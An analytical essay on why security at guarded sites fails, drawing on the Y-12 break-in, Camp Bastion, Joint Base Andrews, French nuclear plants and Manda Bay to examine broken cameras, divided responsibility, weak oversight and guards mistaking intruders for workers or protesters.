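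The officers on duty had the most immediate use for the list, but nobody told them about outages when they started their shifts. They often learned that a camera was dead only when they tried to use it to assess an alarm, and so lost time if the alarm was real.

Podonsky's office inspected Y-12 in 2008 and found serious problems. D'Agostino said NNSA had validated that all the findings, including those about the cameras, had been closed. Podonsky believed conditions then deteriorated in 2010 and 2011.

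Suppose all 50 cameras at a site work on the day it closes a finding about broken cameras, but every camera that fails afterwards waits 180 days for repair. Six months later, about 19 would be out of service, although the finding would still be closed. Inspectors would learn more by checking the repair time a few months later than by checking the cameras on the day the finding closes.

### Compensatory measures

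When a camera fails, the usual compensatory measure is to send an officer to check each alarm in its zone, which is reasonable for a few days. At the imaginary site with 50 zones, one camera per zone and two nuisance alarms per zone each day, one dead camera means two extra trips a day. If each trip takes 15 minutes, the officers lose half an hour a day.

With 16 dead cameras, officers make 32 trips a day, which take eight hours in total. In a storm that sets off 50 alarms in two hours, about 16 come from zones without a picture, and checking those takes four hours of officers' time, so two officers would do nothing else for the whole storm. They may also be the officers who have to respond if one of the alarms is real, and Y-12 had recently reduced its patrols. The load at Y-12 may have been heavier, because Representative Jim Cooper told the Armed Services Committee that the site had hundreds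 of false alarms a day, though he gave no source for the figure.

Sending an officer is also slower than looking at a screen. Suppose an intruder needs ten minutes from the first alarm to reach the target, and enough guards can arrive seven minutes after somebody judges the alarm genuine. If an operator takes one minute to check a camera, the guards arrive with two minutes to spare. If an officer takes five minutes to drive there and look, they arrive two minutes late. The 1993 guide called for measures that gave "equivalent detection capability" until the repair was complete. With these times, a patrol car would not meet that standard, even if officers checked every alarm.

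At Y-12, compensatory measures took away much of the pressure to repair broken equipment. Federal officials told the inspectors that once the contractor had identified a fault and put a measure in place, they had no way under NNSA's oversight system to push for the repair. One official said the site might never repair some equipment because of cost and risk, which would make the measure permanent. Friedman told Congress that the measures had been in place "for much too long" and were no longer short-term.

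The incentives probably made this worse. B&W maintained the cameras, but a different company employed the guards. When B&W postponed a repair, it saved its technicians' time and used up the guards' time. The extra work would have appeared in the guards' hours, if anybody counted it at all.

The Pantex Plant needed federal approval for compensatory measures, and after the break-in at Y-12, NNSA officials concluded that Y-12 should have had the same rule. But approval at the start does not stop a measure from lasting too long. An expiry date would help more. If a named manager had to renew each measure every week, that manager would have to sign about 26 times during a six-month outage.

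The official accounts seem to disagree about whether Y-12 had too many stopgap measures or too few. The inspectors blamed overreliance on them. Huotari reported that NNSA's contracting officer, Jill Albaugh, wrote to B&W in August 2012 that proper measures to cover the broken cameras were not in place. Both can be right if the measures existed on paper but guards did not carry them out. When the alarms went off during the break-in, nobody promptly sent an officer to look. Officers who had not heard that a camera was broken would not have known in advance to take its place.

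### The movable camera

Two of the activists had come through a hole in the outermost of the three fences around the uranium building and were cutting the next one when the officer inside failed to see them on his movable camera.

According to the inspectors, one reason NNSA prohibits using such cameras unlocked is that an intruder may be able to follow the camera's motion and stay out of its view. The intruders at Y-12 were in camera view, so that was not the problem there.

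Another advantage of a fixed camera, its unchanging view, seems more relevant. The operator learns what the empty zone looks like, and a system can replay the seconds before the alarm. An operator with a movable camera first has to find the right place, and while the camera turns, everything in the picture moves, which makes two people at a fence harder to spot.

The officer might still have missed them on a fixed camera, but the outage left him with a tool that made his lapse more likely. Inquiries list the lapse and the broken camera separately, which makes them look like two unrelated pieces of bad luck.

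### Whether the outages line up

Any large site has broken equipment. Even if repairs take ten days, the 50-camera site in the table has at least one camera out about three days in four, so a backlog alone does not explain a break-in. It is more useful to check whether the outages line up along one path.

Suppose 25 of the cameras watch an outer fence and 25 watch an inner one, so that an intruder heading straight in passes one of each. If two cameras are out at random, the chance that both are on the same path is one in 49, or about 2%. If 16 are out, the chance that at least one path has no working camera is 97%, and the average number of such paths is between two and three. Eight times as many broken cameras produce, on average, 120 times as many paths with no working camera. A repair backlog can therefore grow for a while without much effect and then quickly become dangerous.

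Assuming that cameras fail at random is also optimistic. Neighboring cameras may share a power supply or a cable, so a single tripped breaker can take out several at once. There can then be an unwatched path through the perimeter even when the list of faults is short.

At the 2012 hearing, Representative Morgan Griffith guessed that either more than one or two cameras had been out or the activists had inside information. The first guess is reasonable. If two of 50 cameras are out, an intruder who picks a spot at random has a one in 25 chance of finding a dead camera there. If a third are out, the chance is one in three, about eight times as high. Albaugh also wrote in a letter to B&W that many cameras were not working, so there is little need for inside information to explain why the activists entered where a camera was out.

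At Y-12, the fixed camera was out of service, a feature of another security device had failed, and NNSA had left out a barrier around the building during construction. A map of the daily repair list would have shown the broken camera. It might not have shown the failed feature, because the tests did not look for such faults, and it would not have shown the missing barrier, because a repair list covers only installed equipment. For the same reason, such a map would not show places where a museum or base never installed a camera, which was one of the problems at the Louvre.

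A better daily check would cover each route to the target and record what still works there and what was never installed. If a route depends on an officer in a car to assess every alarm, its camera should be repaired first, whatever its official rating.

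## Budget cuts, divided responsibility and oversight that missed the faults

Checking every route to the uranium building at Y-12 would have meant checking cameras, fences, patrols and the officers at their posts, but no company at the site was responsible for all of them. NNSA contracted directly with B&W Y-12 to run the site and with WSI Oak Ridge to supply and train the guards. B&W maintained and tested the sensors and cameras, but its contract specifically excluded the guards.

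The DOE Office of Inspector General thought this split had led to conflicting priorities. B&W's project manager put off fixing known problems with the new alarm system. WSI, whose officers had to use the system, could recommend a delay but couldn't require one. Only NNSA had authority over both companies.

### Who made the cuts at Y-12

The $150 million that Y-12 planned to spend on security in fiscal 2012 comes to about $410,000 a day, so this was hardly a neglected site. But in December 2011 NNSA told Y-12, along with the rest of its complex, to plan for less security money. These are the main cuts to barriers and guards:

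| Cut | Who decided | On the night of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Delay barrier at the uranium building | NNSA, before construction ended in 2008 | Missing |
| Nightly interior patrols | WSI, after NNSA's instruction | Ended |
| Roving patrols | WSI, after NNSA's instruction | Reduced |
| 70 protective force jobs | WSI, after NNSA's instruction | Announced but not carried out |

The 70 job cuts in the last row would have removed roughly 15 guard posts, since it takes four or five people to fill one post around the clock. If each person cost $100,000 a year, the cuts would have saved $7 million, less than 5% of the security budget. WSI cancelled the plan after the break-in, so these cuts can't explain why nobody stopped the activists.

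Officials gave different reasons for leaving out the barrier. One told the inspectors that the building itself was secure enough without it, while others blamed the budget. The first reason applies to theft but not to damage from outside.

The patrol cuts probably mattered less than they seem to. If intruders are in view for 20 minutes, an hourly patrol has a one in three chance of passing in that time, and a patrol every two hours has a one in six chance, so even hourly patrols would usually miss them. The alarms had already gone off, and sending one officer to look would have been more useful than either patrol schedule. The cuts may still have left fewer officers nearby to send.

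NNSA headquarters officials defended the reductions by citing better technology and changes in the site's footprint. But Y-12 gave up patrols while its new alarm system still had many known problems and could not yet replace those patrols.

### Reports built on self-assessments

Three levels of management should have caught the faults. The contractors assessed their own performance, NNSA's site office based its quarterly reports on those assessments, and NNSA used the reports to rate the contractors highly. Since at least 2010, this system had indicated that Y-12's physical security was working as intended. Senior NNSA officials told the inspectors that the site had been considered one of the most innovative and higher-performing in the complex.

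Three reviewers who each catch half of all faults and work independently will together miss one fault in eight. If the second and third rely on the first one's report, the three will miss half of the faults, even though the organization chart looks the same in both cases.

The federal officials who believed they could not intervene while compensatory measures were in place had another reason to hold back. One said they had been instructed to evaluate only whether the contractors accomplished the mission, not how they did the work. That approach suits a guard force less well than a factory, where an overseer can count the output. A badly guarded site may have no breaches simply because nobody has tried to get in, so an overseer who ignores how the guards work has little else to evaluate.

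D'Agostino told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that it was unacceptable for site officials to think they were not allowed to oversee a contractor in this way. They may have misunderstood the policy, but they did so at a time of political pressure for less oversight. The directors of the weapons laboratories had complained that oversight was burdensome. In February 2012 a National Research Council committee had concluded that safety and security at the laboratories no longer needed special attention, and in May the House had passed a bill to loosen oversight. Mark Gaffigan of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said its reviews had found that the problem was ineffective oversight, not excessive oversight.

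Warnings from outside this chain did reach senior officials. Members of Congress cited a Washington Post story about a classified 2010 inspection that had reportedly found broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards at Y-12. Poneman would not discuss the inspection's contents in public. D'Agostino said he usually read the executive summaries of such inspections and got a briefing, and conceded that he needed to read every page. Additional independent inspections would not have helped much if senior officials did not read the reports in full.

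### The test that reached the guards early

A month after the break-in, Energy Department inspectors arrived to examine Y-12's security and test the guards' knowledge. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August 2012, an inspector found a copy of the next day's test in the patrol vehicle of the WSI official escorting him.

According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), the inspectors had emailed the test, with its answers, to B&W and to NNSA's local office to check its accuracy. B&W forwarded it to a WSI manager, who sent it to two officers. One of them mentioned it at a daily meeting and emailed it to the shift captains as a study aid. At least two captains passed it on, and a lieutenant made copies for the guards.

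WSI's people all denied intending to cheat. The DOE Office of Inspector General had no direct proof against them but found the denial hard to believe, partly because the document's header identified it as a test. The officer who sent it to the captains had also warned that it would not be a good idea for a guard to have the questions in hand during an audit. That warning was missing from one of two copies of his email that WSI later handed over. He said he had printed an edited version by mistake, and WSI fired him. The investigators could not determine whether the omission was a cover-up.

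The inspectors rewrote the test before anyone took it, so the leak did not affect that inspection, but it does cast doubt on earlier results. A 2004 investigation had found that two members of Y-12's protective force saw computer simulations of four test scenarios in advance, and investigators heard of similar conduct at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s. A B&W official said he had handled such questions in the same way at another site. High scores at Y-12 may have reflected preparation for the test more than readiness for an intruder.

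The leak also shows why the self-assessments were so hard to replace. The federal security official who received the test said it wasn't his role to comment on it. The inspectors said they sent tests to the contractors because federal officials at the sites often lacked the knowledge to comment on them. NNSA disputed that its oversight system had contributed to the leak and blamed a contractor official who abused his position of trust. Both explanations can be true, but only the watchdog's explains why the contractor had the test.

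### Camp Bastion

At the hearing on 12 September 2012, Representative Griffith asked whether the Army could guard the perimeters of nuclear sites, since it had historically done that rather well. Two days later, the Taliban got into one of the largest coalition bases in Afghanistan, even though thousands of soldiers were inside.

Camp Bastion was the British part of a complex in Helmand Province that also included the American Camp Leatherneck and the Afghan Camp Shorabak. The fence around the complex was about 40 kilometers long. At about 10 p.m. on 14 September, 15 heavily armed men in US Army uniforms cut through its eastern side and split into three teams of five. They attacked the airfield, killed two US Marines and destroyed six Harrier jets, according to US Central Command, which appointed two generals to investigate. Seventeen other people were wounded. Coalition forces killed 14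 of the attackers and captured the other. Petren (2017), in *Improving Joint Doctrine for Security in Theater*, put the damage at more than $200 million and wrote that the first of the base's quick reaction force reached the attackers 16 minutes after the shooting began.

#### The empty towers

Eleven of Camp Bastion's 24 guard towers were manned that night. The British report repeats this figure from the American report, so the two are not independent counts. Tongan troops manned six of the towers, and British soldiers on loan from other units manned the other five under an arrangement known as the "camp tax".

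Tower 16, the closest to the hole in the fence, was empty. Tower 15 was manned, but a rise in the ground blocked its view. The guards in Tower 17 could have seen the spot, but it was about 250 meters away in low ground, and there was almost no moonlight. The investigators went up Tower 17 after dark and agreed that a careful intruder would have been hard to spot from there. They did not find enough evidence to support reports that the Tongan guards had been asleep. The guards lived on the lower floor of their towers, and Marines who ran past may have mistaken the off-duty pair for the ones on watch.

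The decision to leave Tower 16 empty "contributed directly" to the failure to detect the attackers early, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Afghanistan—Camp Bastion Attack* (2014). When committee members reminded Lieutenant General David Capewell, who oversaw British operations abroad, that more than half the towers had been empty, he replied, "He who defends everything defends nothing" (Owen, *British officer rejects blame for Camp Bastion attack*, 2013).

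This is right as a general principle, but it is a poor defense of leaving these towers empty. A commander responsible for two provinces cannot put a guard everywhere, and the Americans at Camp Leatherneck also manned only about half of their towers. However, the Tongans kept four people at each manned tower, two on duty and two resting. Manning the 13 empty towers the same way would have taken 52 more people, in a complex that Petren says housed more than 20,000 coalition personnel. After the attack, the base manned every tower.

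Leaving a tower empty is safer if something else covers the gap, though nobody kept a constant watch on the ground between the fence and the airfield. A camera on a tethered balloon could see that ground, but operators used the camera to scan the whole complex and its surroundings, an area of about 100 square kilometers. The officer in charge of protecting the Marines' aircraft called the perimeter fence a "single point of failure".

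#### Warnings before the attack

The British Ministry of Defence counted around nine breaches of the perimeter in 2011 and 12 in 2012. British personnel attributed them to low-level crime, mostly scrap metal theft. That explanation was often plausible, but in July 2012 a surveillance camera filmed two people coming through the fence at night, moving around near the airfield and leaving by the same hole. Petren places that breach in the area the Taliban used two months later.

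Even if all these intruders were scrap thieves, the breaches showed that people could get in unseen. British patrols drove along the perimeter twice a day to look for holes. If the patrols were 12 hours apart, a hole would go unnoticed for six hours on average. The patrols could therefore report that somebody had been inside, but they would rarely catch anyone.

There were other warnings that year. In March, an Afghan interpreter drove a stolen vehicle onto the airfield, nearly hit the American commander, Major General Mark Gurganus, and set himself on fire. In June, a Pentagon assessment team listed uncontrolled access to the airfield among six vulnerabilities, but commanders were not required to fix them or the team to return and check. In July, the Harrier squadron that later lost its jets made its own assessment and asked for barriers. The Marine air wing refused because it lacked materials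 and engineers.

The base responded to the March incident mainly by guarding against vehicles. It strung concertina wire around vulnerable parts of the airfield and began digging a ditch and bank shortly before the attack, but the attackers came on foot and cut the wire.

The Independent reported that the Ministry of Defence had rejected a better fence because of its cost, but Capewell denied this. The House of Commons Defence Committee saw no evidence that the British chain of command had turned down any such proposal, and thought another fence was unlikely to have changed the outcome much. However, the ministry had refused to give the committee the most senior British report on the attack, so the lack of evidence counts for less than it usually would.

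#### Two camps and two commands

A 2011 agreement let Britain and the United States each run its own camp in its own way. The British protected Camp Bastion, including the airfield, although many of the aircraft there belonged to the Marines. Each camp's security commander reported to a different superior, and the British chain of command ran to a headquarters in the United Kingdom and did not include Gurganus.

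During the March incident, American and British officers in the joint operations center gave orders at the same time, which slowed the response. Gurganus's staff drafted a new agreement that put one commander in charge of the base and its guards. A joint steering group did not accept it, and higher headquarters did not support it. British witnesses later could not tell the House of Commons Defence Committee who in the group had rejected the draft, or why. Capewell called the old agreement "very adequate" and said the new one had been under development.

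The Marines' air wing, the main user of the airfield at Bastion, had no plan to defend its squadrons there and was not included in the British defense plan. Its leaders told the investigators that they relied on others for protection, but they did not know what British forces could do. The British had left half of the towers empty.

The inquiries were also divided by nation. US Central Command examined only American responsibility, and the House of Commons Defence Committee set out to examine the British side. The US Marine Corps asked Gurganus and the air wing's commander, Major General Gregg Sturdevant, to retire. Capewell acknowledged British errors but said they were not culpable, while the committee held that British commanders bore some responsibility. Neither inquiry was responsible for judging how the two halves of the defense worked together.

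### RAF Brize Norton

On 20 June 2025, Palestine Action activists got into RAF Brize Norton, the main British base for military transport and refueling aircraft. They rode electric scooters up to two Voyager aircraft and sprayed red paint into the engines. Police put the damage at about £7 million. Press reports later described weak fencing around parts of the base.

The government's Strategic Defence Review, published 18 days before the break-in, warned that bases needed better protection. That left far too little time to build anything, so the warning is better evidence that officials knew of a general problem than that they ignored a specific one. Funding for base security increased after the break-in. The Ministry of Defence has not made the details of its own security review public, so it is hard to say whether the base lacked money, detected the activists too late or was slow to respond.

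### Was contractor cost-cutting the cause?

Representative Jan Schakowsky argued at the Y-12 hearing that a site this sensitive should have federal guards, and she questioned why WSI's parent company still got such work. Friedman's office had already suggested in November 2011 that the department consider making its guards federal employees. The contractors can fairly be criticized, since WSI cut the patrols and B&W delayed repairing the cameras.

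Public bodies made several of the decisions that mattered most, though. NNSA left out the barrier, removed the sensors from the new alarm system and told the site to plan for less money. At Camp Bastion, soldiers guarded the stretch of fence that the Taliban cut, while a private company manned the towers at Camp Leatherneck, which was not the target. That doesn't show that private guards are better, because the attackers chose a stretch with hills and gullies, while most of the complex looked out on flat desert. The Air Force also guarded Joint Base Andrews itself. These cases show that such failures can happen without a contractor. Nobody has published the failure rates needed to tell whether contractors make them more likely.

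Lack of money and people explains the failures better than private profit does, especially at Bastion. The American command in the region shrank from about 17,000 Marines to 7,000 between March and September 2012. Higher headquarters turned down Gurganus's request for more guards. The air wing cut its support squadron, which supplied engineers and military police, by 80%. One artillery unit was down to 110 Marines and had several other jobs, so it could spare only one squad a day to patrol outside the complex.

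The American investigators still rejected this as an excuse. Almost all the significant weaknesses were fixed quickly after the attack, which they took as proof that the commanders had already had enough people. Their argument relies partly on hindsight. Commanders who have just lost six jets will accept trade-offs they would have refused a week earlier, and every Marine who guards an airfield is unavailable for other tasks. But the argument is convincing for the measures that needed the fewest resources, such as 52 more people in the towers or a plan that told the squadrons what to do in an attack.

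The British Ministry of Defence said its force protection personnel at Bastion had grown from about 110 in 2009 to 293 by the time of the attack. Drawdown alone therefore doesn't explain the empty towers in the British sector.

### Did anybody own the whole system?

The rival explanation is that each organization looked after its own part and nobody was responsible for the whole. It correctly predicts where the gaps would be. At Y-12, when one company's cameras broke, another company had to make up for them with extra patrols. At Bastion, the weak spot was the ground between the British fence and the American aircraft.

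Petren, a US Air Force major, draws a comparison with Bagram Air Base, which between 20 and 30 Taliban fighters in American uniforms attacked in two places at once in May 2010. The defenders spotted and stopped them outside the perimeter. One Air Force commander was responsible for defending Bagram, and Petren considers this a critical reason for the better result. However, he was arguing for his own service's model. The two bases also differed in terrain and in the number of troops available, and the Bagram attack came before the drawdown. With only two bases compared, the evidence is suggestive.

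Putting one organization in charge is not enough to prevent failures. The Secret Service was in charge of protecting the White House, and it still removed the sound from its own alarm. NNSA put Y-12's guards under B&W within weeks of the break-in, and around the same time B&W passed on the test that ended up in the patrol car. Nor is a single command strictly necessary when people are frightened enough to cooperate. At Bastion, the base manned all its towers and adopted a common defense plan before it got a single commander in December 2012.

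Each site had a person or agency responsible for its security, but nobody at either site assessed the combined effect of the separate decisions. NNSA held both contracts at Y-12, and US Central Command found Gurganus ultimately responsible for protecting his forces. At Y-12, officials justified the missing barrier by the strength of the building, the reduced patrols by better technology, and the broken cameras by the fact that officers could go and look. Each weakness might have been acceptable if the other protections had been intact.

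Suppose three independent layers each catch 80% of intruders, so 0.8% get past all three. A manager who lets one layer fall to 50%, assuming the other two are unchanged, expects 2% to get through and may reasonably accept that. If three managers each do this to their own layer, 12.5% get through, about 16 times as many as before. Each manager can show a calculation that was correct when it was made. Only someone who sees all three cuts and has the power to refuse the third could notice the problem and stop it.

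## Intruders taken for workers or harmless protesters

Even a manager who knows every gap in a site's defenses depends on how staff judge a stranger. In several of these breaches, someone saw or heard the intruders and assumed there was an innocent explanation.

That explanation can be wrong in two ways. A guard may mistake an intruder for someone with permission to be there, such as a roofer or a contractor, or may know that the person has no permission but assume that he means no harm. A badge check or a phone call can correct the first error within minutes, because the site has a record of who has permission. The second is harder to correct, because nobody can look up a person's intentions and an intruder has every reason to lie about them. A site can get rid of most errors of the first kind, but it has to plan for some of the second.

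### The hammering at Y-12

At Y-12, the activists beat on the outside wall of the uranium building with a hammer, and officers on duty took them for maintenance workers. The officers told the DOE Office of Inspector General that they often had no advance notice of scheduled maintenance, and that it was not unusual for workers to arrive unannounced in the dark.

NNSA questioned whether this was accurate, so the inspectors asked the plant shift superintendent's office. Officials there confirmed that roofers, utility repair workers and fire personnel worked early in the morning. But they said such work went through an approval process, which included people from the guards' own company. The inspectors could not reconcile the two accounts.

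Both accounts may be true. WSI's managers could have approved a job without anyone telling the officers at their posts, who also weren't told which cameras were broken. Neither side was neutral, since the officers needed their mistake to look reasonable and the superintendent's office had a procedure to defend. But the office did confirm the most important point, that people worked there at such hours.

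Suppose workers make noise outside a building on 50 nights a year and intruders do so once in ten years. An officer who assumes any hammering is maintenance will be right 500 times for every time he is wrong. A nightly list of approved jobs costs almost nothing, and if it covers 98% of the real ones, only ten will be missing over ten years. When the officer hears hammering that isn't on the list, the chance of an intruder is then one in 11, about 45 times the one in 501 chance he would assign without the list.

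The officers also had evidence from several alarms that had already gone off at the building that night. Workers with permission would presumably have come in through a gate. Maintenance was therefore a poor explanation for the hammering, though it would have been a good one without the alarms.

### Five hours at Joint Base Andrews

At 7:16 a.m. on 4 February 2021, a gate guard at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland, the home of the president's aircraft, let in a driver who had no connection to the base. The man was not on the access list and had no military identification. Even after watching the video, the guard could not remember whether the man had shown any ID, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Inspector General*. The guard was fully trained but told investigators about being distracted by a personal matter and becoming complacent.

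The man drove around the base and stopped at its store. Investigators could not establish where he was between 7:16 and 8:10, or between 9:34 and about 11:45, when somebody saw him in the passenger terminal beside the flight line. These gaps cover about three of his first four and a half hours on the base.

Shortly after noon, the intruder walked onto the flight line through an automatic gate that had stuck open about 18 inches. Staff had reported a fault in the gate before, and it had supposedly been fixed. Nobody had reported a new problem in the days before the breach. Security patrols on the flight line should have seen him, but nobody noticed him walking to a C-40, a military version of the Boeing 737 that carries senior officials.

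The intruder at Joint Base Andrews boarded a military plane that was open for training. *‘Distracted’ guard let intruder who entered military plane onto Joint Base Andrews* (Dickstein, 2021) reported that two crew members watched him board and then leave a few minutes later, but neither challenged him. An official in the terminal had noticed his hat, which was bright red or pink with balls on top that looked like mouse ears, and alerted security forces, who arrested him as he walked away from the plane.

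Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, suggested to reporters that the people on the flight line might have taken the man for a contractor because of his clothes. According to Air Force Times' *Cascading series of security failures allowed man to wander JBA*, the report noted that, apart from the hat, he was dressed much as civilians there commonly were. But the report's explanation is that the crew were concentrating on their training, with a "reasonable expectation of security while parked inside a restricted area".

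That expectation may be the more interesting explanation, because it could apply even if the crew never thought about contractors. When the outer gate and the flight line gate both work, almost everyone who reaches an aircraft has permission, so being there suggests that a person has it. The man therefore looked less suspicious the farther he got. But the crew's check mattered only if both gates had failed, and in that case his being there was no evidence of permission.

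Said called the guard's mistake an individual failure and found no systemic problem at the base. That conclusion is reasonable for the guard, since the training and procedures were sound, but it is harder to accept for the breach as a whole. The U.S. Air Force listed three separate failures in its summary of the review, and the guard's distraction can't explain the faulty gate or the two crew members who said nothing.

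The base planned to install more cameras and motion sensors. According to *Distracted Guard, Gate Malfunction Allowed Intruder to Board Aircraft* (2021), the inspector general found that more surveillance would not necessarily have kept the man out, although a system for tracking vehicles or people could have given the base a better idea of where he was. A camera would not have helped the crew, who were already looking at him. He was noticed because of his hat rather than any equipment on the base, and an intruder in an ordinary cap would probably have had longer before he was caught.

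The man told investigators that he "just wanted to see airplanes", and Said had "zero reason" to think the man meant harm. Said added that the man could never have reached the president's aircraft, which were about a mile away behind much stronger security. This may all be true, but nobody aboard the C-40 knew it when the man walked in.

### Greenpeace at the French nuclear plants

The French cases involve the second error, taking intruders for harmless protesters, because activists who climb a fence and unroll a banner are obviously not staff. Greenpeace got into French nuclear sites in 2007, exposing weaknesses that led the state to create special gendarmerie platoons for the plants in 2009. A 2015 law raised the penalties for breaking in, which now range from one to seven years in prison and from €15,000 to €100,000 in fines, depending on whether the intruders came as a group, caused damage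 or carried weapons.

The chairman of the National Assembly's commission of inquiry noted at a February 2018 hearing with Greenpeace's Yannick Rousselet that activists had recently entered two plants run by the state-controlled utility EDF (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 3*, 2018).

Rousselet told the commission that the real question was whether the gendarmes could stop actual terrorists, and he thought there were too few of them for some scenarios. Dominique Minière, who ran EDF's nuclear and thermal plants, replied that their job was to take up positions at the potential targets, not to chase intruders, and that EDF set their numbers by counting those targets. Claire Landais, the head of the government's defense and security secretariat, agreed that the gendarmes go to the targets and not to the attackers. The commission's report, *La sûreté et la sécurité des installations nucléaires*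 (Pompili, 2018), quotes all three.

If the gendarmes take the same positions whoever has come over the fence, the most important part of the defense doesn't depend on identifying the intruders correctly. Saboteurs who looked like activists would still find armed men at the equipment they had come to destroy. So when the gendarmes stay away from activists wandering about the outer part of a plant, that doesn't prove nobody is in control, although it can look that way.

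Pompili contrasts this approach with two others. Germany chose the "bunker", where thick walls and doors protect the reactor and guards matter less. China, Russia and the United States use the "fortified castle", where at least two watchtowers cover every point of the inner zone and guards may open fire as soon as they detect an intrusion. She warns that guards could injure or kill harmless people under the castle approach. Her description doesn't fit every American nuclear site. At Y-12, a weapons site rather than a power plant, three people cut their way to the uranium building and nobody fired.

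The French approach has weaknesses too. The gendarmes respond first, and local reinforcements or elite police units follow if the danger proves real. Somebody still has to judge what the intruders want, and a commander used to Greenpeace protests may call for help late. The approach also protects only what the planners have listed as a target, so gendarmes guarding the safety equipment do not stop an intruder who has come for something else.

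It also requires enough gendarmes to cover the targets at any hour. There were 1,024 for 20 sites, or about 51 per site. Staffing one post around the clock takes four or five people, so an average site would have 10 to 13 on duty. The commission found that the number present was sometimes very small, and recommended at least four per reactor at all times. A plant with four reactors would then need 16 on duty and 64 to 80 in total. EDF pays for the platoons, at an average of €4.4 million per site each year, so following the recommendation would have raised its costs.

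EDF disputed the commission's work in *Rapport de la commission de l’Assemblée nationale sur la sûreté* (2018), a reply published within four weeks that lists 80 alleged inaccuracies, 35 of which EDF calls factually false. EDF's count of its critics' errors and Greenpeace's opinion of the platoons both deserve some skepticism. The description of what the gendarmes do is more reliable, because EDF's director and a senior state official both gave it under oath.

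### Manda Bay

The Americans stationed at Manda Bay in Kenya had grown used to having no enemies nearby. Their fortified living area, Camp Simba, had towers, lights and a guarded entrance, but their aircraft stood at a poorly protected airfield about a mile to the south. At 5:20 a.m. on 5 January 2020, 30 to 40 fighters from al-Shabaab, the Somali militant group, attacked both sites. They killed three Americans, wounded three more and destroyed six aircraft.

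The first Americans to notice the attackers mistook them for hyenas. Two people were checking the airfield from a truck when one of them saw shapes through a handheld thermal scope. They drove to within 10 or 20 meters, and the person with the scope made out three men kneeling with weapons pointed at the aircraft and the runway. The attackers fired two rockets at the truck. The second killed Specialist Henry Mayfield, while the other person, who was unarmed, escaped on foot and hid for about twelve hours.

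These two thought they were looking at an animal, so they made neither of the errors above. Unlike the officers at Y-12, they also went to look. Thick vegetation had hidden the attackers, and their guess was sensible on an airfield where wildlife was a known problem.

The more serious mistake, already years old by then, was assuming that an attack was unlikely. The base had never been attacked in its sixteen years, and its staff had visited the nearby village, the pier and the beach without trouble. The Department of Defense's *Consolidated Summary of Approved Findings, Recommendations and Action* (2020) includes US Africa Command's conclusion that the base's leaders and their predecessors had been "lulled by the benign threat history". An intelligence report in December 2019 mentioned a possible attack, but those who saw it did not think it worth passing on because they judged that al-Shabaab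 was unlikely to attack Americans in Kenya. The same assumption had shaped the defense plan, which did not properly cover a ground attack on the airfield.

Sixteen years without an attack was too short a record to show that the airfield was safe. If attacks come at random at a steady rate, a base attacked on average once every five and a half years still has about a 5% chance of going sixteen years without one. The airfield had also operated full-time only since 2016, with up to 11 aircraft, which made it a much more attractive target. Only the four years since then are a fair guide, and a base attacked on average once every 16 months has about the same chance of going four years without an attack.

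The investigators did not find that greater suspicion, or any other single measure, would have stopped the attack. They thought the planned wire fence would only have kept animals out, and that the attack would have succeeded even if every pending project had been finished and the vegetation cleared. General Stephen Townsend, who led Africa Command, accepted this but still criticized the leaders for not using the sandbags, wire and barriers they had at hand. He also softened the finding that the guards' training was "grossly deficient". He thought their preparation roughly matched everybody's mistaken view of the threat.

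The French plants also had a long history of harmless intruders, but EDF's plan still put armed gendarmes at the targets, whereas the plan at Manda Bay depended on no intruders coming.

### Why the assumption survives

People keep assuming that strangers are harmless because they are nearly always right, which is also why operators dismiss alarms. Guards who wave cars through without looking get home on time and hear no complaints about the queue, so they come to think the checks don't matter much. Aircrew who never question visitors come to the same conclusion.

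Someone who questions a stranger may find that the stranger is a senior officer, or a contractor who is already late. They have to put up with the stranger's irritation immediately, while the benefit goes to the organization and is almost always that nothing happens.

### What a challenge is worth

The rarity of hostile strangers is a good reason to expect that the next one is harmless. It does not settle whether to ask him who he is, because that also depends on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the chance that an unexplained person is hostile, $L$ the loss if he succeeds, $c$ the cost of a challenge, and $q$ the amount by which the challenge lowers a hostile person's chance of success. Challenging him is worthwhile if

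$$p \times q \times L > c$$

Suppose one unexplained person in 10,000 is hostile, the possible loss is $1 billion and a challenge costs $50 in everyone's time. The expected loss from letting the person pass is up to $100,000, or 2,000 times the cost of asking. A challenge would save less than that, because some hostile people would fail anyway and others would talk their way past the question. But even if it lowers a hostile person's chance of success by only one percentage point, it saves an average of $1,000 per person challenged and costs $50.

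All of these numbers are invented, and no site knows its own $p$, but the answer does not require a precise value. If a challenge lowers an intruder's chance of success by 10 percentage points, it is worthwhile as long as at least one unexplained person in two million is hostile.

The result depends on the stakes. With a possible loss of $1 million and the same 10 points, a challenge saves $10 and costs $50, so a guard at an ordinary office parking lot can reasonably let people walk by. The result also depends on how many people are unexplained. If poor paperwork leaves hundreds of legitimate workers unexplained every day, guards will soon ask their questions as carelessly as some operators close alarms. A site therefore needs its list of approved jobs before guards start challenging people, so that they have only a few to challenge.

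Even then, the work is discouraging. A guard who challenges five people a day, 220 days a year, needs about nine years to get through 10,000. Those challenges cost the site $500,000, which is well worth it if they catch one person who could have done $1 billion of damage, but the guard spends those years bothering innocent people. Unannounced tests would help, as they do with alarms, and one a month would make up about one challenge in 90. Supervisors would help at least as much by backing the guard when an important visitor complained.

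### Does this justify violence?

A tiny chance of a huge loss can justify challenging everybody the guards can't identify, but it doesn't justify shooting them. If one person in 10,000 is hostile, challenging everybody delays 9,999 innocent people by a few minutes, while shooting everybody kills them. Challenging a person, containing him and using force against him are separate decisions, and each needs its own evidence.

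A challenge also supplies some of that evidence. Suppose one in 1,000 harmless people can't give a satisfactory explanation, while half of hostile people can't. When somebody fails the challenge, the chance that he is hostile rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 21. That is ample reason to keep him where he is, away from the target, and call for help, but not to shoot him, since about 20 of every 21 people who fail are harmless. Whether to use force depends on what he does next, such as drawing a weapon or breaking into a place where he could kill people.

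Containment also lets guards treat apparent protesters decently without being sure that they are protesters. The first officer at Y-12 was right to hold fire, but he could have done so without letting the activists wander about and take things out of their backpacks. Guards can tell little about intruders' intentions from a banner, just as they could not tell whose side the Camp Bastion attackers were on from their US Army uniforms.

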